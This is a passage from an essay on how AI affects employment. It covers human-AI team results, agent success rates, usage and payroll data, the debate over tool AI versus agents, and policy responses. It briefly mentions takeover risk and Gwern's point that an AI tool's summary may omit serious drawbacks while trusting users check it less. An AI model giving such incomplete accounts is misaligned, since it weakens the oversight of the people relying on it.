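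In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when people outperformed the AI. In one bird identification experiment, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding a person usually hurt performance. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

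The hotel reviews are a real example of the table's last row, and they show that a person can lower output through poor judgement as well as delay. The AI systems in these experiments are old, and many of the tasks were short and artificial. But better AI doesn't obviously strengthen the case for teams, since it would outperform the person more often. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though few experiments tested creative work.

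OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has newer evidence from the company's own research staff on how much AI agents can do without help. The figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without human intervention.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
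| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates between August and mid-October also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise could partly reflect better delegation.

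Agents with a 46 percent success rate can still replace a lot of labour. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. Agents try every task, a person spends half an hour checking each result, and people redo the 54 failures from scratch. The checking takes 50 hours and the repeat work 162, so the team needs 212 hours of human time instead of 300. A manager could use the saving to get more done or to employ fewer people. This calculation assumes that checkers spot every failure, which is optimistic, and leaves out the price of the agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, so computing costs still limit how cheaply firms can replace people.

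### What happens in workplaces that use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its AI system, Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, checks something or tries to learn. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business uses through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns, compared with about half on the Claude.ai website. Augmentation's share of website conversations then rose. Anthropic put it at 52 percent in November 2025, with automation at 45 percent, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 53 percent for February 2026.

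These figures appear to favor augmentation, but users were also moving their more automated work off the website. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition of the Index that coding was shifting to automated workflows in the API. Yet automation's share of API traffic fell sharply. This may be partly because Claude Code, the company's coding agent, splits one job into many small requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks.

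By the June edition, Anthropic (2026) was also rating how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, another of the company's products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work, so a person's part in the work can shrink even when the task stays the same. For example, writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

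The Index can't show whether a worker meets the condition P − A ≥ w. A person may spend an hour refining a report with Claude because the refinements are valuable, or out of habit. In the June edition's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 57 percent felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may be right, but people earning the temporary premium in Restrepo's model would feel the same. The sample is also unusual, with about 30 percent of respondents in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

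Payroll records are a better guide to what employers want. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. It adjusts for shocks that hit a whole firm. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work. That pattern supports the economists' distinction between automation and augmentation, though the comparison can't rule out every other cause, such as a slump in technology hiring.

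Later interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) support this. People at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They also said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which gives the pro-worker economists some support because managers can choose how to reorganise them. Drago and Laine had predicted that firms would stop recruiting juniors before they dismissed anyone, so low layoffs alone aren't evidence against their prediction.

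*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, is the most detailed account of a single employer. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees built tools to monitor the agents instead. Managers now look more for autonomy and judgement in new staff, and less for technical expertise.

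For now, this makes people with good judgement more valuable. But it also gives the company a reason to let agents proceed without review where it adds little, as in the last row of the claims handler's table. Anthropic is not a typical employer and may be years ahead of most.

### Why people might still be needed

Much human work persists because AI can't yet do it well, and jobs that depend on that gap are secure only while it lasts. When the June survey asked Claude users which tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often cited work that takes judgement and an understanding of context. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than newcomers did. OpenAI's researchers make similar complaints about their agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).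 They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

Some tasks need a person however capable AI becomes. A drug trial needs human volunteers, and a jury needs citizens. There are probably few such jobs, and many that look similar depend on a rule that could change, such as a law that requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge design. As long as the law remains, the engineer has work even if their approval adds nothing to the design.

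Preferences for human work could support far more jobs, but only if the people paying hold them. For example, a diner who wants a human waiter creates a job for one. More than half of the survey's respondents hoped for an economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work or still have careers that matter, but an employer who can get the same result more cheaply has no need to grant that wish.

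Restrepo doubts that such tastes are absolute. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a human. He therefore treats the "human touch" as something that enough compute can make up for, which keeps the ceiling on wages in place. If some buyers would refuse any machine at any price, α would be infinite for that work, the ceiling would disappear, and pay could rise as those buyers grew richer. Live music, sport and care for the very old are plausible candidates, since people pay partly for a person's presence. But if most income goes to the owners of compute, as Restrepo expects, the number of these jobs will depend largely on what the owners want to buy, or on how widely society shares that income.

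## Can tool AI and public policy keep the augmentation path open?

One way to keep people in work is to build AI that can't finish the job without them. Tool AI answers questions, gives advice or does bounded tasks under human direction, whereas an agent pursues goals on its own. Writers on AI safety proposed tool AI to prevent accidents and takeovers, but it might also protect workers because a tool needs a user.

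### From Google Maps to a ban on AGI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea of tool AI. In a passage that the essayist Gwern reprints in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky says that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route that the driver may ignore, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even AGI could run as a tool, and would be far safer that way.

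In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than a single all-purpose AI. He still took the danger from agents seriously. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he calls the importance of such concerns "assumed, not debated".

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, set out a legal programme for tool AI in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He would forbid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their makers can guarantee that they are safe. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of these properties.

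| System | Highly capable | General | Autonomous | Under Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed under existing vehicle rules |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed, with ordinary liability |
| Expert adviser that can't act by itself | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed, with ordinary liability |
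| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden until guaranteed safe |

Aguirre would also forbid superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and enforce the ban by capping computing power. The caps would start at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. He thinks they are too blunt to stop AGI, so for AGI he relies on safety licences and strict liability. The maker of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove fault.

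Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, which would help governments enforce the caps. But better algorithms would weaken the caps by reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which that amount fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years.

Drago and Laine rely more on new products than on bans. They divide agency into goals, situational awareness, planning, implementation and action, and want developers to build AI for some of these parts while people supply the rest. They compare the human role to a chief executive's, who can lead a company even if someone on the staff is better at each part of the job. In April 2025 they saw an opportunity for such products because AI was still poor at long tasks. They conceded that agents that handle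 every part may outcompete these products in the long run.

### A safe tool can still make expertise worthless

Tool AI leaves the action to a person, but it isn't necessarily pro-worker, because it can still make that person's knowledge less valuable. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, takes no action by itself, yet digital maps made London taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable. The economists' hypothetical aircraft Automator is also a tool in this sense, because a person still carries out every repair, but it makes a mechanic's training worthless.

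Even an agent could pass the economists' test. For example, a robot that explored deep-sea wrecks by itself might create new work for archaeologists by giving them far more finds to interpret.

Aguirre doesn't expect his plan to protect wages. He thinks that stopping AGI would spare many jobs from outright replacement, but that huge displacement would probably still happen over the years. He therefore recommends some form of universal income or assets, and more pay and respect for work that is hard to automate.

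Tool AI does more to preserve political power. If a drone can't fire without an operator, a government needs operators, who may refuse to fire. But that check works only while operators use their own judgement. Aguirre imagines an executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, until the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". Gwern adds that a tool's summary may leave out a serious drawback, and that people check a tool less the more they trust it.

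### Do tools turn into agents?

Gwern argues that competition will turn tools into agents, because people want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why the pressure to take people out of a process grows as AI gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster.

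Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better AI takes only six seconds, the whole process takes 66 seconds, and removing the person makes it eleven times faster.

Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the software's suggestions. Gwern reports that by around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

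Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tool AIs, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computing time can learn more efficiently than one that only answers questions. An agent can always act as a tool by only giving answers, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when not to take other actions.

Gwern concedes that laws and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents. Aguirre's liability rule would work this way, and its effect fits into the earlier condition for keeping a worker beside an AI system. If running the AI alone exposes a firm to expected damages of L an hour, the worker is worth keeping when

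P − A + L ≥ w

In the second stage of the claims handler example, the handler added $5 an hour but cost $25, so the insurer would keep the handler if L were at least $20. In the last stage, when the handler slowed the AI down, L would have to be at least $27.

Rules can therefore make augmentation more profitable than automation, but they have to create stronger incentives as AI improves. The incentive from liability is likely to weaken instead, because a more reliable AI causes less damage. Liability protects jobs in which people prevent harm. Once people no longer prevent harm in those jobs, only a direct legal requirement for human involvement would keep them there.

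So far the market has moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. In April 2025, Drago and Laine pointed out that the fastest-growing AI start-up was Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic, admittedly an unusual employer, were working far more hours than its staff. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

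### How far away is AGI?

Pro-worker tools are a safer investment if AGI is a long way off. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they doubted AGI was "anywhere close to imminent", though they couldn't rule it out. They argued against firms holding back from pro-worker tools in the expectation that AGI will arrive soon, because people can use such forecasts to argue against almost any long-term investment. They thought it wiser to prepare for several possible futures.

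The strength of this answer depends on how quickly the investment pays off. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build and earns $3 million for each year in which people still do the work. A firm that is sure the work will last only three years would expect to lose $1 million by building it. A firm that thinks three years and ten years are equally likely can expect the tool to earn $19.5 million, so it should build it.

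At the launch of their paper, the three economists argued that automation is difficult, takes time and isn't inevitable, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). Johnson called the current path "avoidable". Acemoglu said that government couldn't change it alone, and that researchers inside the industry would have to change their priorities.

OpenAI's agents have since become much better at finishing research tasks without help, and some people in the industry expect AGI far sooner than the economists do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that there is a 60 percent or greater chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). His forecast covers only AI research, but faster research could also bring forward the automation of other work, such as nursing or plumbing.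 The economists' view that AGI is distant looks weaker than it did in February, but their advice to prepare for several futures doesn't depend on that view, as long as the investments pay off early enough.

### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call tools versus agents a "false choice". They founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI. They argue that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

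Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one with a unique and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They place full automation in the second group. A company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, whereas vacuum cleaners would need a person in each room.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have often left useful inventions unused. For example, the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also cites renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He thinks augmentation needs similar help soon, because its natural customers are ordinary people who want to stay employed, and they can pay for it only while they still have wages.

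Renewable energy is a good precedent for changing the order in which technologies arrive, but a poor one for making augmentation last. Solar power became competitive because panels got cheaper. In a team of a person and an AI system, mass production can make the AI cheaper, but it can't do much to reduce the income the person needs to live on.

Barnett and colleagues concede that AI will augment people in the short run and that policy can delay full automation. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi attributes their decision to found Mechanize partly to a belief that AGI is relatively far off. Even if they are right that full automation will eventually arrive, a fifteen-year delay would cover the rest of a 50-year-old's career. Both sides have also had money at stake. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which built AI models aligned to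 individual users. According to his MATS profile, *Luke Drago*, the start-up recently joined Thinking Machines, another AI company.

Drago and Laine think it is worth keeping humans relevant for even a few more years. The extra time would give more people a stake in the AI economy, and it would let voters notice what is happening and organise before they lose their economic leverage. Drago and Laine compare a sudden transition to Russia's "shock therapy" in the 1990s, when a few oligarchs quickly took over much of the country's wealth. They acknowledge that people might not notice the danger if change is too slow, but they expect AI to move fast enough to avoid this.

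Delaying full automation could slow medical progress. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring cures that could extend billions of lives, and Aguirre accepts that slower medical progress would be a real drawback of his plan. Extra time is therefore most valuable if governments use it to build protections that still work when human labour is no longer needed, such as wider ownership. If they only postpone job losses, people earn wages for a few more years but are no better protected when they lose their jobs.

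Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest that society may have more time than capability figures imply. They think how fast people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than progress in capability does. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises their example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

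Slow institutions only partly protect workers, because legislatures are slow too and delay inside companies can end suddenly. Gwern's ‘tech economics’ directory describes how firms built around human workers underuse existing technology until a crisis leads them to adopt it abruptly.

### Can policy keep up?

Acemoglu and colleagues give two precedents for using public money to spread technology. A 2009 law paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. A programme created in 1996 subsidises internet access in schools, and by 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had wifi.

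Regulation and antitrust can also take years. The European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. Congress can change a tax quickly once it agrees, but training for a job such as air traffic control takes years.

AI capability has grown much faster. Drago and Laine cite the research group METR, which found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the limit would rise from one hour to 64 hours, or eight working days, in three and a half years. AI will probably take longer to master tasks that are vague or hard to judge. Still, officials who design a ten-year programme today have to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it.

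Parts of the economists' nine-policy programme existed before they proposed it. The US patent office began adding AI search tools to its examiners' software in 2021, and almost 80 percent of examiners had used them by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call one of these tools pro-worker. More than half of US states already let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

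However, the federal government has moved in the opposite direction on taxes and training data. A July 2025 law permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it, which favours machines over staff. According to *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), the government filed a statement in a case against OpenAI in September 2026, supporting the view that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in eight such cases, counts 142 in American courts, so judges could still decide otherwise.

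Some of the nine policies would also be much more likely than others to remain effective if AI could do most work. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, beyond a certain point, redistribution will matter more than steering. The policies most likely to remain effective are those that affect ownership, revenue or public oversight.

| Policy | Would it still help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI expertise in government | Yes | Officials would have more AI to oversee |
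| Antitrust | Yes | It can spread control over AI, though it would save few jobs |
| Equal tax treatment | Yes, for revenue | Governments would need to tax capital as wages shrank |
| Protection of expertise | Partly | A right to payment can outlast a job, but loses value if AI stops needing human data |
| Health and education spending | Partly | Voters could choose to keep paying for human carers and teachers |
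| Worker voice | Partly | Legal rights could remain, but strikes would lose their force |
| Research grants | Little | Research on human oversight would be the main exception |
| Prize competitions | Little | Employers would have little reason to adopt the winning tools |
| Looser licensing | Little, and it could do harm | It could remove rules that require a person |

Cutting taxes on labor may not save jobs if AI is much cheaper than workers. If a worker costs $25 an hour, $5 of it in tax, and an AI does the same work for $3, abolishing the tax still leaves the worker $17 more expensive. Taxing capital could replace the lost revenue, but the government would then depend on AI profits instead of its citizens' work, which is how the intelligence curse begins.

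Governments have more room than private firms to protect jobs. Government insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of American health care, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. A private firm that keeps unnecessary staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but voters can choose to keep human nurses and teachers and pay for them through taxes. That protection would last only as long as voters could still influence what governments do.

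Some of the most durable policies are slow, so governments would have to start them while people still have leverage. An antitrust case that takes five years is of little use if it begins after a few companies control most of the economy.

Looser licensing could backfire, because licences are among the rules that require a human to do the work. If legislators get used to relaxing them whenever the software improves, they may eventually let the software do the work alone.
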